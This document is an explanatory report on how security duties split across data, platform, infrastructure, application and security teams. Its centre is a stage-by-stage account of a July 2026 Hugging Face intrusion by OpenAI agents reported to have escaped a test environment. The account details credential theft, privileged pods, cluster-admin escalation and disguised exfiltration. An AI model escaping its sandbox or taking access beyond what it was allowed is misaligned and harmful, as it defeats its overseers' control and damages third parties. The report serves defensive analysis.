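# Shared responsibility for AI infrastructure security: who owns each defensive step when an attack crosses team boundaries

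## AI infrastructure, the teams that run it and the attacks that cross it

AI infrastructure is the computers, clusters, software, data stores and accounts that an organisation uses to train, store and serve AI models. In a sizeable organisation, one team prepares the data, another maintains the machines, another writes the application that customers see, and a security team monitors all of it with varying degrees of access. Intruders who break into one team's system can often use what they find there to enter another team's system. How far the attack then gets depends on whether anyone was responsible for stopping it at that point.

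### From raw data to an answer

A hypothetical insurance company wants a model to draft replies to customers' letters about claims. The work starts in a data pipeline, the chain of programs that collects, converts and checks data. The insurer's pipeline gathers old letters and staff replies, converts scans to text, removes names and discards duplicates. The pipeline is hard to defend because it has to open files that came from outside the company.

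The cleaned letters go to a training cluster, a group of machines managed as one by software, very often the open-source system Kubernetes. Google Cloud's *Get started with Kubernetes* defines the basic terms. Each machine, physical or virtual, is a node. Programs run on the nodes inside pods, the smallest units that Kubernetes deploys, and a control plane tracks the cluster and assigns each pod to a node. A pod holds one or more containers. Kubernetes' *Containers* defines a container as a package of an application and the other software it needs, so that it behaves the same way wherever engineers start it. Containers on one node usually share that machine's operating system, so an intruder who gets out of a container and onto the node may reach whatever else is running there.

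Kubernetes is also common at the later stage of inference, when a finished model is run to answer requests. In an annual survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes, 66% of AI adopters used it to scale inference (*Kubernetes fuels AI growth organizational culture remains the decisive factor*, 2026). The share among companies at large is probably lower, because 98% of the organisations surveyed had already adopted tools of this kind.

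When the training job fetches the letters, it has to prove its identity to the data store with a credential, such as a password, key or token. People have user accounts for this purpose and programs have service accounts. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that if an engineer doesn't assign an account to a pod, Kubernetes attaches the default account of the pod's namespace (a section of the cluster, often one team's) and supplies credentials for it. The default account starts with almost no permissions, but if somebody adds some for one pod, every other pod that uses the account gets them too. In current versions, pods automatically receive short-lived tokens, which Kubernetes replaces as they expire. Administrators can still create tokens that never expire, but the project advises against them because anyone who copies one can keep using it.

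Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights, which goes into a model store (often called a registry) along with its version, logs and test results. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into machine-learning operations, also relies on the store for an earlier version to go back to if someone tampers with a model.

The model goes from the store to an inference server, software that loads it and answers requests. The insurer also wants to send some work, perhaps translation, to models that other companies run, so it sets up an AI gateway, a service through which applications reach several model providers. According to Kubernetes' *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* (2026), such gateways limit how much each user can consume, control access to models and inspect the traffic. They can also add the outside provider's credentials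 to outgoing requests. Application developers then never have to handle the credentials, but this also puts them all in one place.

The last component is the application, the claims tool that staff open in a browser. It may look up the customer's policy and attach it to a question before sending both to the model, a technique called retrieval. When it does, the data pipeline supplies data to the application as well as to training.

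*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, describes what an intruder can gain from these parts. An inference server that requires no login gives away expensive computing time and can let a stranger copy or corrupt the model. Experiment trackers, which record training runs, hold data and credentials. One exposed configuration file can reveal which providers a company uses and its keys for them. Malicious code in a popular gateway library ends up in the path of every request. Yang and colleagues built a scanner for such problems, so they have some reason to stress them, but they describe the mechanisms as mundane. They consider the amount of unmonitored software that now has these problems to be new.

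### Who runs what

Five teams recur in descriptions of this work, though the names vary. A typical division looks like this:

| Team | What it usually runs | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data pipelines; stores of training and retrieval data | The programs that convert letters and attachments |
| Infrastructure | Machines, networks, storage, cloud accounts | The nodes under the cluster and the network around it |
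| Platform | Kubernetes, training tools, model store, inference servers, AI gateway | The cluster that the other teams share |
| Application | The product, its code and its own databases | The claims tool and its record of conversations |
| Security | Central logs and alerts, security rules, investigation of incidents | Very little of the system itself |

A team's remit is the set of systems and tasks that others expect it to look after. The line between the platform and infrastructure remits is probably the least settled. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, puts internal infrastructure teams and outside cloud companies under one heading, "AI Platform Provider", and warns that roles vary widely between organisations.

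The division of teams also depends on the size of the organisation. Small firms merge the teams, sometimes into one engineer who runs the pipeline and the cluster and works on security when there is time. Yang and colleagues observe that individuals or small teams with limited security expertise frequently deploy AI software, often within direct reach of untrusted networks. Large laboratories split the teams further, for instance into one group for training clusters and another for serving models to customers. Zhang and colleagues propose a detailed division into eight roles, which separates data scientists from data engineers and assigns different people to release software, run the machine-learning pipelines and secure them. They apply the framework to a pedestrian-detection system but do not survey how companies actually organise themselves. Even with roles defined this carefully, three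 of the eight include monitoring, and companies whose teams formed without a plan are unlikely to have less overlap.

Every extra team also adds hand-offs, the points at which a warning, task or decision passes from one team to another.

### Five defensive steps

Most of the daily work of defending these systems comes down to patching, privilege reduction, access control, runtime detection and recovery.

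Patching means replacing software that has a known flaw with a corrected version. NIST, the US standards institute, includes in it identifying the patches that matter, ordering them by urgency, obtaining them, installing them and verifying that the installation worked. When the maker of the insurer's inference server publishes a fix, the platform team installs it, and somebody checks that the forgotten copy on the test cluster has it too.

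Privilege reduction means taking away permissions that a person or program doesn't need. It follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each only the permissions its task requires. NIST's definition of *least privilege* covers programs acting for users as well as the users themselves, which matters in a cluster, where programs make most of the access requests. For example, if the insurer's training job can read every data store in the company, an administrator restricts it to the one folder of letters it needs.

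Access control decides whether a request gets through. The insurer's inference server, for example, refuses any request without a valid credential. Access control overlaps with privilege reduction, and in Kubernetes, role-based access control serves both. They differ mostly in timing. Access control checks each request as it arrives, while privilege reduction reviews permissions granted earlier and withdraws those no longer needed. An organisation that checks every request strictly may still leave unneeded permissions in place.

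Runtime detection means noticing an attack while the systems are running. It depends on telemetry, the logs and signals that systems send for monitoring. At the insurer, a container that converts letters normally contacts only one data store. If it starts requesting credentials from the control plane, an alert goes to an analyst, who must determine whether an intruder or a new release caused the request.

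Recovery means removing the intruder and returning the systems to a state that people can trust. After a break-in, the insurer's infrastructure team rebuilds the affected nodes, and the platform team rotates credentials, which means replacing them so that stolen copies stop working. NIST (2025) recommends that organisations integrate incident response across their operations. The insurer needs this because its security team may lead the investigation but usually can't rebuild a node or replace the gateway's keys without the people who run them.

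### An attack that touches three teams

The insurer's customers can attach documents to their letters. Suppose an intruder sends an attachment that exploits a flaw in the program that converts documents to text. The flaw is publicly known, but nobody has installed the fix. The intruder can now run code in one container of the data team's pipeline. This container is a foothold, the first system on which an intruder can run code or read data. By itself it gives the intruder little, because it holds little besides a few letters.

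But the container also has a service account. Months earlier, to get a late project working, an engineer on the platform team gave that account permission to read every credential stored in the cluster, and the permission is still there. One of the credentials opens the application team's database of customer conversations. The intruder uses it from inside the company's network to copy the conversations. The database's access control works as designed and allows this because the credential is valid.

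Lateral movement is going from one compromised system to others inside the same organisation. A multi-stage attack is an intrusion made of successive steps, each using what the previous one gained. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, part of a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, notes that intruders may use legitimate credentials and the tools already on a system instead of installing their own, and that this may be stealthier. In the example, the application team has trouble spotting the attack because its logs show its own credential reading its own database.

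Either patching the converter or withdrawing the permission would probably have kept the conversations safe, and an alert on the container's unusual requests might have brought an analyst in time. None of these measures is technically hard. But the data team uses the converter inside a container image that the platform team supplies, so each team could reasonably assume the other was patching it. Responsibility for the permission is also unclear, because the platform team granted it at the data team's request and either team might have been expected to ask for its removal.

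In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker entered through the data-processing pipeline, then took credentials and reached several internal clusters. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) attributes the attack to an OpenAI model that had broken out of a test environment.

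### Two divisions of responsibility under one name

A shared responsibility model is a table that shows which security tasks fall to a provider, a customer or a named role. The best-known models cover only providers and customers, so people who work in security may understand the phrase differently from how it is used here. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) traces the idea to the early years of cloud computing, when companies were moving their systems onto rented machines and did not know whether they or the provider would be liable for a breach. Both ended up with part of the responsibility. Providers secured the cloud itself, meaning the hardware and the software that divides it among customers, while customers remained responsible for what they put there, including their data, accounts and settings.

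Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI separates the platform (the AI model and the infrastructure under it) from the application and from usage, which includes user accounts, devices and rules for staff. The division of responsibility depends on what the customer buys. With a finished product, or software as a service, the provider handles most of the security work. With a managed model service, or platform as a service, the customer builds and protects its own application on top. With rented machines, or infrastructure as a service, the customer runs nearly everything above the hardware. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products to limit the customer's work. It also sells those products, but the reasoning holds, because an insurer that rents bare machines has to patch its own inference servers, whereas the provider does this for a finished assistant.

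Such a model does not specify who at the insurer installs the patch. Microsoft's diagram divides the tasks between "you" and Microsoft, but at the insurer "you" is five teams. From here on, the main subject is how teams inside one organisation divide the work. The contract with the provider still matters, because it determines which tasks the organisation has to divide. Some newer frameworks cover both the split with the provider and the split between internal teams. CoSAI, for example, asks who is responsible "internally and externally".

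Dividing the work inside an organisation requires distinguishing accountability from responsibility, which everyday English treats as synonyms. The accountable party makes the decisions and answers for the result, while the responsible party does the work. For example, CoSAI makes application developers responsible for building the mechanism that lets a human stop an AI agent, and makes the organisation that deploys the agent accountable for the policy on using that mechanism. Published documents do not always keep the two terms distinct. CoSAI itself calls its framework "primarily an accountability framework" but says in the same sentence that it answers "who is responsible".

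At the insurer, the head of the platform team might be accountable for patching the inference servers. She decides whether to take the claims tool offline to install a fix, and she must explain why if it is never installed. The engineers who install the fix are responsible, though some may work in the infrastructure team and report to someone else.

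## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, stage by stage and team by team

Hugging Face published several of the configuration mistakes that let an intruder through in July 2026, which companies seldom do. *Every credential was a read*, an analysis by the access-management software vendor Delinea, credits Hugging Face with naming a missing policy, an over-broad role and an attack that its own detection system had reconstructed but not escalated. These details make it possible to follow the intruder from one kind of team's systems into the next.

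Hugging Face has not published its team structure, so this section assigns the stages to the five teams from the insurer example according to what each system does. At Hugging Face, one group of engineers may well look after several of these systems.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the intruders were AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation, and the research institute METR counted roughly 700 of them.

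### Dates and counts

Hugging Face wrote its first account, the disclosure of 16 July, within days of the response, while it was still assessing the damage. On 27 July it published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Investigators recovered the actions from logs on an outside machine that the intruder had used as a base, and matched them to Hugging Face's own records.

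The first disclosure mentioned both "more than 17,000 recorded events" and tens of thousands of automated actions, and press reports such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* repeated the larger figure. The later count is the better one to use, but it covers only what investigators could recover, so the true number may be higher.

The first disclosure described lateral movement "over a weekend", while later accounts describe an attack of more than four days. Both are right, because the intruder spent the first two days mostly outside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 3,779 actions on Thursday 9 July, when the intruder was setting up its base, and 1,135 on Friday, when it was exploring. The count rose to 7,677 on Saturday, then fell to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. OpenAI's technical report on the incident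 dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, so the intruder was inside for at most about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend.

### From a dataset to the machine beneath it

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that open the datasets its users upload. Like the insurer's document converter, these workers have to process files from strangers.

The intruder started with other people's accounts. OpenAI found that on 10 July the intruder came across 14 Hugging Face user credentials that somebody had left in a public dataset, and confirmed that the accounts could upload material. The account holders were best placed to keep those credentials private. Hugging Face could have searched for exposed credentials and revoked them, but this probably wouldn't have hindered the intruder much, since a platform built on public uploads has to accept files from strangers.

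The intruder then tried to make a worker fetch data from the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which a rented machine gets its credentials. According to Elastic, which sells detection software, these attempts failed because the dataset loader accepted remote addresses only from an allowlist of approved destinations.

But the allowlist covered only remote addresses, not files on the worker, as noze points out. The intruder uploaded a dataset that made the loader return the worker's local files, including production credentials and the worker's source code. This first route only read files. The first disclosure had described both entry routes as ways of running code, which Elastic's account corrects. The intruder later used the second route, a template in a dataset's configuration, to run its own code and gain a foothold. OpenAI counts 41 workers on which its agents eventually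 ran code.

Unlike the insurer's converter, Hugging Face's loader had no published patch, so the data team would have had to find the problem itself by asking what a hostile dataset could make the loader do. Reducing the worker's privileges could still have limited the damage. If the worker had held only the production credentials for its own task, the file-reading route would have given the attacker much less.

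With code running on a worker, the intruder could contact the metadata service directly. The loader's allowlist protected the service against requests made through the loader, but nothing protected it against requests from inside the pod. Hugging Face blocked those only after the incident, noze reports. By function, the data team owns the allowlist and the infrastructure team owns the network block. Each team may have regarded the metadata service as already protected, though nothing Hugging Face has published shows this.

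The intruder next used the machine's identity to obtain credentials for a storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* explains that the driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The intruder created one with access to the underlying machine's files, took full control of that node and spread to eleven nodes. Deleting the pods would not have been enough to remove the intruder, because they replaced themselves.

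Two measures, both normally the platform team's responsibility, could have stopped the attack at this point. A narrower role for the storage driver would have blocked the new pod. An admission policy, a rule the control plane applies before letting a pod start, could have rejected any pod requesting such access to the machine. Hugging Face acknowledged that the role was too broad and that the policy was missing.

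Permissions elsewhere in the cluster were tighter. OpenAI describes another agent that obtained a node's temporary credentials and tried to list more of the cluster and read its stored secrets. The cluster denied these requests because the credentials covered only the node and its pod. The node's permissions were properly limited, but the storage driver's role gave the intruder a way around the limit.

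### From one machine to several clusters

Kubernetes stores credentials for programs in objects called secrets. One secret at Hugging Face held 136 keys, according to trackr.live. They included a key to the company's private network and the credential for a connector, an internal service that several clusters shared.

The connector caused the largest jump in access. Hugging Face had mistakenly put the connector's account in a group to which Kubernetes gives unrestricted rights. Delinea quotes the timeline: "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". The intruder gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI describes narrower access, with administrator-equivalent rights on one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another, but also says the intruder controlled systems in more than one cluster. According to OpenAI, the intruder went from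 running code in a single worker pod to having administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The secrets also included a signing key that Hugging Face's systems used to issue identity tokens. The intruder could use the key to make valid tokens whenever it needed them, so it no longer had to steal any.

The network key let the intruder enrol machines it chose in the company's 181-device private network. Hugging Face had put its code repositories behind that network as an extra protection, which the stolen key removed. OpenAI reports that its agents downloaded four private repositories, modified one and opened a draft request to merge the change, which started an automated build. The request was closed and no change reached a release. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's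 description, unless the review covered only what remained after the clean-up. The published container images and packages matched their expected fingerprints.

The table sets out each stage with the kind of team whose area it was.

| Stage | Kind of team | Defensive step that could have ended it | State of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of exposed user credentials | Application, with the account holders | Access control: find and revoke them | Weak: the credentials still worked |
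| Attempt to reach the metadata service through the loader | Data | Access control: address allowlist | Effective |
| Loader returns local files, then runs code | Data | Patching: correct the loader before an intruder finds the flaw | Absent |
| Worker contacts the metadata service directly | Infrastructure | Access control: block pods from the service | Absent |
| Worker to node | Platform | Privilege reduction: narrow the storage driver's role | Weak |
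| Worker to node | Platform | Access control: admission policy | Absent |
| Collection of stored credentials | Platform | Privilege reduction: store keys separately, for fewer readers | Weak |
| One cluster to several | Platform | Privilege reduction: remove the connector's unrestricted rights | Weak |
| Entry to the company network and code | Infrastructure and application | Access control: require more than a stored key | Weak |
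| Activity inside production | Security | Runtime detection: escalate the correlated signals | Weak |

The platform team appears most often because the team that runs a shared cluster also runs most of the places where an intruder can cross from one system to another. How often a team appears is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its work. The network key shows why blame is hard to assign. It was in a secret store that the platform team would run, and it opened a network that the infrastructure team would run. An infrastructure engineer reviewing the network would see a valid key, and a platform engineer reviewing the secret store would see one entry among 136. Neither would learn from their own system alone that an attacker who compromised a dataset worker could reach the company's source code.

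### How correlated signals exposed the intrusion

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to separate likely attacks from everyday noise in security telemetry. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, writes for SANS, a security training institute, that the early probes individually fell below the thresholds for escalation. The system flagged the compromise by connecting several signals.

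Accounts differ on how well this worked. Hugging Face's first disclosure credits the correlation of signals with exposing the intrusion. noze, summarising the later timeline, writes that the defenders lacked correlation. Delinea reads the same timeline as an admission that the system correlated the attack correctly but failed to escalate it. Delinea's reading fits the first disclosure better, and it also fits noze's own statement that the alert's severity was not raised as it should have been. The system probably correlated the signals correctly but ranked the alert too low for anyone to act on it at once.

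Hugging Face's repair to its alerting supports this. A serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday, and the last recorded action came on Monday afternoon UTC, after the security team had cut network access. The failure seems to have been in passing alerts from the detection system to a person, which is the security team's own responsibility, so better coordination with the data or platform team would not have fixed it.

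### The forensic work that hosted models refused

The investigators then had to work out from more than 17,000 recorded events which credentials the intruder had taken and which activity was a distraction. They first tried leading AI models hosted by other companies, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

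Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

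The investigators also recovered four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs had found, according to noze, because they worked out how the intruder had disguised much of its traffic. A team that rotated only the credentials found by the simple search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

Such a fallback model also needs an owner. The security team would use it, but the platform team would normally run the inference server and control the GPUs. Hugging Face's business is hosting models, so it could set one up during an incident. At the insurer, an analyst might have to ask another team for scarce machines over a weekend, and might need approval to put attack data on them.

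### What the intruder reached

On 16 July Hugging Face reported that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It had not yet determined whether customers were affected. The later timeline identifies five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest they are connected with challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. The only other customer records the intruder read were operational metadata about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

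Lee writes that, according to Hugging Face, no user data was taken. That summary is therefore too generous unless "user data" excludes the five datasets. OpenAI reports that its agents also copied rows from private datasets and downloaded a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud environments, code repositories and internal messaging service as well.

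Hugging Face also concluded from network records that nobody had extracted the dataset server's database in bulk. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that such a finding does not mean nothing left the environment. Some data did leave. OpenAI describes an agent encrypting a 16 MB private archive, splitting it and uploading the parts to a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. A control that flags only large transfers to unfamiliar destinations could easily miss this upload.

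### The repairs and the teams they would fall to

Hugging Face closed the loader's two entry routes, which is a job for the data team. The platform team would be responsible for the stricter admission controls on the clusters. It would also need to correct the storage driver's role and the connector's rights. The first disclosure does not list these two corrections among the repairs, but they are needed to fix the weaknesses. Blocking pods from the metadata service is mostly infrastructure work, although the platform team would have to check which pods had been relying on it.

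The infrastructure team would also rebuild the compromised nodes. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had left test code across the systems that the responders could not tell from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so rebuilding was safer than judging each file. The rebuild also required work from teams whose systems the intruder may never have used.

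Rotating credentials needed more teams than any other step. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had touched, then began a wider precautionary rotation and advised its users to replace their own access tokens. The platform team can replace a key in the secret store, but the team whose service accepts that key has to revoke the old one. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation, Hugging Face had already rotated two of them, which is some outside evidence that the rotation went well.

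The faster paging of responders falls to the security team, as does choosing the fallback model for forensic work.

### Ordinary failure or machine speed

Security specialists disagree about how much it mattered what kind of intruder it was. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) sees ordinary architectural and operational failures that most mid-size organisations would recognise in their own systems. He argues this mainly about OpenAI's side, but the failures on Hugging Face's side also support his argument well. noze, which concentrates on Hugging Face, blames three common misconfigurations for making the incident serious: the connector's unrestricted rights, a signing key among the cluster's secrets, and a network key where a compromised program could reach it.

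A patient human intruder could have used every weakness in the table, and a narrower role or an admission policy would have blocked a fast intruder as well as a slow one. Speed does not explain the late response either, because thirteen hours, though quick, is long enough for a responder to wake up, read an alert and disconnect a cluster.

Lee disagrees. He argues that an automated attacker does not pause between phases or give up after failed attempts, and that most response plans assume it will. Hugging Face makes a similar point in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), about how many paths such an attacker can test and how quickly it replaces those that fail. Most of the 17,600 actions did not advance the attack. On the Saturday, the recovered actions averaged one every eleven seconds. A human attacker with a weekend to spare might have missed an obscure mistake in a storage driver's role,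 but an automated attacker making thousands of low-effort attempts is much more likely to find it.

Machine speed also made the clean-up harder, because responders had to sort through a great deal of meaningless activity to find what mattered. At one point the intruder went from controlling one cluster to controlling the next in a second, too fast for anyone to intervene.

The Cloud Security Alliance goes further and concludes that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. This incident is weak evidence for that, because basic hygiene was missing where it mattered most. Better hygiene probably would not have prevented the initial foothold, since the loader's flaws had no published fix. But a narrower storage role, an admission policy and a correctly configured connector might have confined the intruder to the workers and whatever their credentials gave access to.

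Hugging Face concluded, in a line noze quotes, that "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." The evidence supports this better than either of the stronger positions. It also affects which work a company should assign first. A security team can recover from a slow alert if the intruder still has several barriers to cross, but some team has to find and remove an excessive permission like the connector's before the attack starts, when nothing appears to be wrong.

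## Why gaps form between teams and why attackers get through them

Removing an excessive permission takes a day of work and might break a working system. If the removal succeeds, nothing visible happens. Every team that could remove the permission can therefore have sensible reasons to leave it in place.

### How a task ends up with nobody

The team that has to put a control in place is often not the team that would suffer the loss it prevents. At the insurer, the data team would have to spend days testing a patch to the document converter, and perhaps halt the pipeline. The intruder who came through the converter copied the application team's conversations, while the data team lost only a few letters. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), expects problems wherever the people who can protect a system would not suffer if it failed. In one of his examples, when an American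 customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and fraud became widespread.

People inside a company also consider their own careers. Anderson notes that managers often knowingly buy second-rate products from famous suppliers, because they are then less likely to lose their jobs if something fails. Similarly, a head of data who is responsible for meeting delivery dates may postpone a patch that could cause a delay, even if installing it would benefit the company as a whole.

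A gap can also form between two teams that are both willing to pay for defenses. The platform engineer who let the converter's account read every credential may have assumed that the data team kept the converter patched. The data team may have assumed that the cluster would contain any program that went wrong. Each team would then have accepted a risk because it relied on a control that the other team did not have. This may have happened at Hugging Face, where the dataset loader's allowlist protected the metadata service against only one kind of request.

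Other systems have no recorded owner. Suppose an engineer at the insurer sets up an inference server for a demonstration, then changes teams and leaves it running. The company sends warnings about flaws to the owners listed in its inventory, so nobody receives one for this server, and it goes unpatched without anyone having decided to leave it that way. Service accounts lose their owners in the same way, and they are harder to retire because an engineer will be blamed if deleting an old account causes an outage but faces no penalty for leaving it alone.

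Information that would expose a gap may stay inside the team that has it, or go to the wrong people. At the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, the warning about the flaw behind its breach never reached the people who should have installed the patch. *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games* (Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan) describes a model that suggests one reason. In it, two parties can share what they know about security, and sharing always lowers their combined costs. But what one party shares helps only the other, so if both are free to choose, neither shares anything. Colleagues usually share more than that, but writing up a weakness for another team takes time and may expose the writer's own mistakes.

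### Varian's model of who makes the effort

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out what happens when several parties share the benefit of a secure system but each pays for its own effort. He had teams of programmers and system administrators in mind. Parties 1 and 2 choose how much effort, x₁ and x₂, to put into a system. A function F combines the two efforts into one number, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. P rises with F, but each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. Party i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ per unit of effort, so it chooses xᵢ to maximise:

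P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

Varian considers three versions of F and illustrates each with the defence of a city. F may be the sum of the efforts, as with a wall whose strength depends on the builders' total work. It may be the minimum, as with a wall of uneven height that attackers cross at its lowest point. Or it may be the maximum, as with several walls where only the highest matters.

A party working alone adds effort until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, which happens where vᵢ × P′(F) = cᵢ. Here P′ is the rate at which the probability rises with effort. Because P′ falls as effort grows, a party with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, puts in more effort before stopping.

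Some invented numbers make the three cases easier to compare. Let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), a simple curve of the right shape. A party working alone then stops at an effort of ln(v/c), where the system works with probability 1 − c/v. Suppose a unit of effort costs either team 1, and keeping the customer conversations safe is worth 12 to the application team and 4 to the data team. Working alone, the application team would stop at a 91.7% probability that the system works, and the data team at 75%.

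If the teams' efforts add up, the application team will bring the total to 91.7% whatever the data team does. That is already more than the data team would choose to reach on its own, so the data team does nothing. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning no team gains by changing its own choice alone.

If security depends on the lower of the two teams' efforts, any effort beyond the other team's level is wasted. The data team will not go past 75%, so the application team has no reason to either. Any equal level of effort below that is also an equilibrium, including no effort at all, because neither team gains by raising its effort alone. Varian treats the highest of these levels as the likely outcome, since both teams prefer it.

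When security depends only on the greatest effort by any one team, only one team works. Varian says it is the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost, but he doesn't mention another possible equilibrium. Suppose the data team has already raised the probability to 75%. The application team then gets a benefit of 0.75 × 12 = 9 without doing any work. To raise the probability further, it would have to redo the whole job itself, which would leave it with 11 − 2.5 = 8.5. It therefore does nothing, and the company stays at 75%.

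| What counts | Who works if each team decides alone | Chance that the system works | Chance if the teams maximised their combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Application team only | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| Minimum effort | Both, at the data team's level or below | 75% at best | 87.5% |
| Maximum effort | One team only | 91.7% or 75%, depending on which | 93.8% |

In the minimum case, if all parties value the system equally but their costs differ, the party with the highest cost sets the level. Adding parties therefore tends to make the system less reliable, whereas in the sum case it makes the system more reliable. Identical parties in the minimum case can reach the best joint result without help, so the loss of 12.5 points in the table comes entirely from the difference between the two teams.

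Laboratory results fit this fairly well. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three cases for free riding, which means relying on others' effort instead of making one's own. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding in the minimum case and the most in the maximum case. When players chose simultaneously, they only partly approached the theoretical ideal.

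### Which defensive steps fit which case

Varian wrote about reliability in general, so applying his cases to defensive steps goes beyond his results. Patching resembles the minimum case. If four teams patch a flawed library and the fifth leaves one copy within an intruder's reach, the intruder can use that copy. Credential rotation is similar, because one overlooked stolen key may let the intruder back in. In both tasks, the team that gains least from the work or finds it hardest tends to set the level of protection for everyone.

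Runtime detection is closer to the maximum case. One alert that reaches a capable analyst can expose an intruder even if four other teams noticed nothing. The danger is that teams rely on one another to do the monitoring, and the team that ends up doing it has little to lose. At the insurer, the platform team might monitor the cluster mainly for outages. The application team may never build alerts for its own conversation database because it knows that somebody is monitoring.

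Varian's three cases fit only loosely here, and he says himself that many systems mix them. An unpatched server does no harm if no intruder finds it, and tight permissions can make it useless as a foothold. Detection often needs logs from several teams, so it depends partly on the sum of their efforts. But an alert also has to get through every hand-off before it reaches a person, so one weak hand-off can waste everyone's work. At Hugging Face, the system probably connected the right signals and then ranked the alert too low.

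### Protection that pays only if others protect too

A team may also skip a control because its neighbours' carelessness makes the control less valuable. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses the example of an airline that screens every bag it checks in but can still load a bomb transferred from an airline that screens nothing.

In their two-party version, each party either pays c for protection or goes without. An unprotected party has a probability p of causing itself a loss L and a probability q of causing the other party a loss L. Kunreuther and Heal set p at 0.2, q at 0.1, L at 1,000 and c at 185. If the other party protects itself, protection costs 185 and going without costs 200 on average, so protection is cheaper. If the other party does not, protection costs 185 plus an expected 100 from the other party's failures, or 285, while going without costs 200 + 0.8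 × 100 = 280 on average, which is slightly cheaper. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both parties protect themselves and one where neither does, and each party is 95 better off in the first.

Computer networks are worse than airlines in this respect, because a bomb explodes only once, while one infected machine can infect all the others. If nobody else protects, the most a party will pay for protection is p × L × (1 − q)^(n−1), where n is the number of parties. This amount falls towards zero as the network grows. Each of the insurer's five teams has four neighbours. With the same figures, a team would pay up to 131 if all four were careless, compared with 180 if it had one careless neighbour and 77 if it had nine.

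The same dependence can work in a company's favour. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions under which a change by some parties leads the others to follow. Coordination is easier when people can see who has already acted. In the experiments in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007), failures to coordinate were widespread when players decided simultaneously and less common when they could move one after another. Varian's model gives the same result for the minimum case, because a party that moves first can count on the other to match it, up to the level the other would choose alone. A team that finishes patching early should therefore tell the others.

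Real people do not follow these models closely. In *Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010), 95 students played a game with two equilibria, in which either everyone or no one paid for protection. The groups reached one of them in about 3% of the initial rounds. Students who had gone unprotected and then suffered a loss were about 9 percentage points more likely to pay in the next round. Students' choices did not measurably depend on whether protection would have been the best response to the other players' last choices. In *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2007), investment depended strongly on whether players could learn what their counterparts had chosen, which fits the point about information that stays inside one team. These studies all used laboratory games rather than observing teams running real systems.

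Laszka and colleagues point out that most of the models also treat the attacker as a fixed hazard. An intruder who looks for the unprotected team does more damage through the gaps than random accidents would. Varian briefly adds an attacker whose effort cancels the defender's. The attacker gives up if the defender's cost is lower relative to what is at stake, but if the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and still faces attacks. Automated intruders like the ones at Hugging Face lower the attacker's cost, which pushes more companies towards the second outcome.

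### Orders from a common employer

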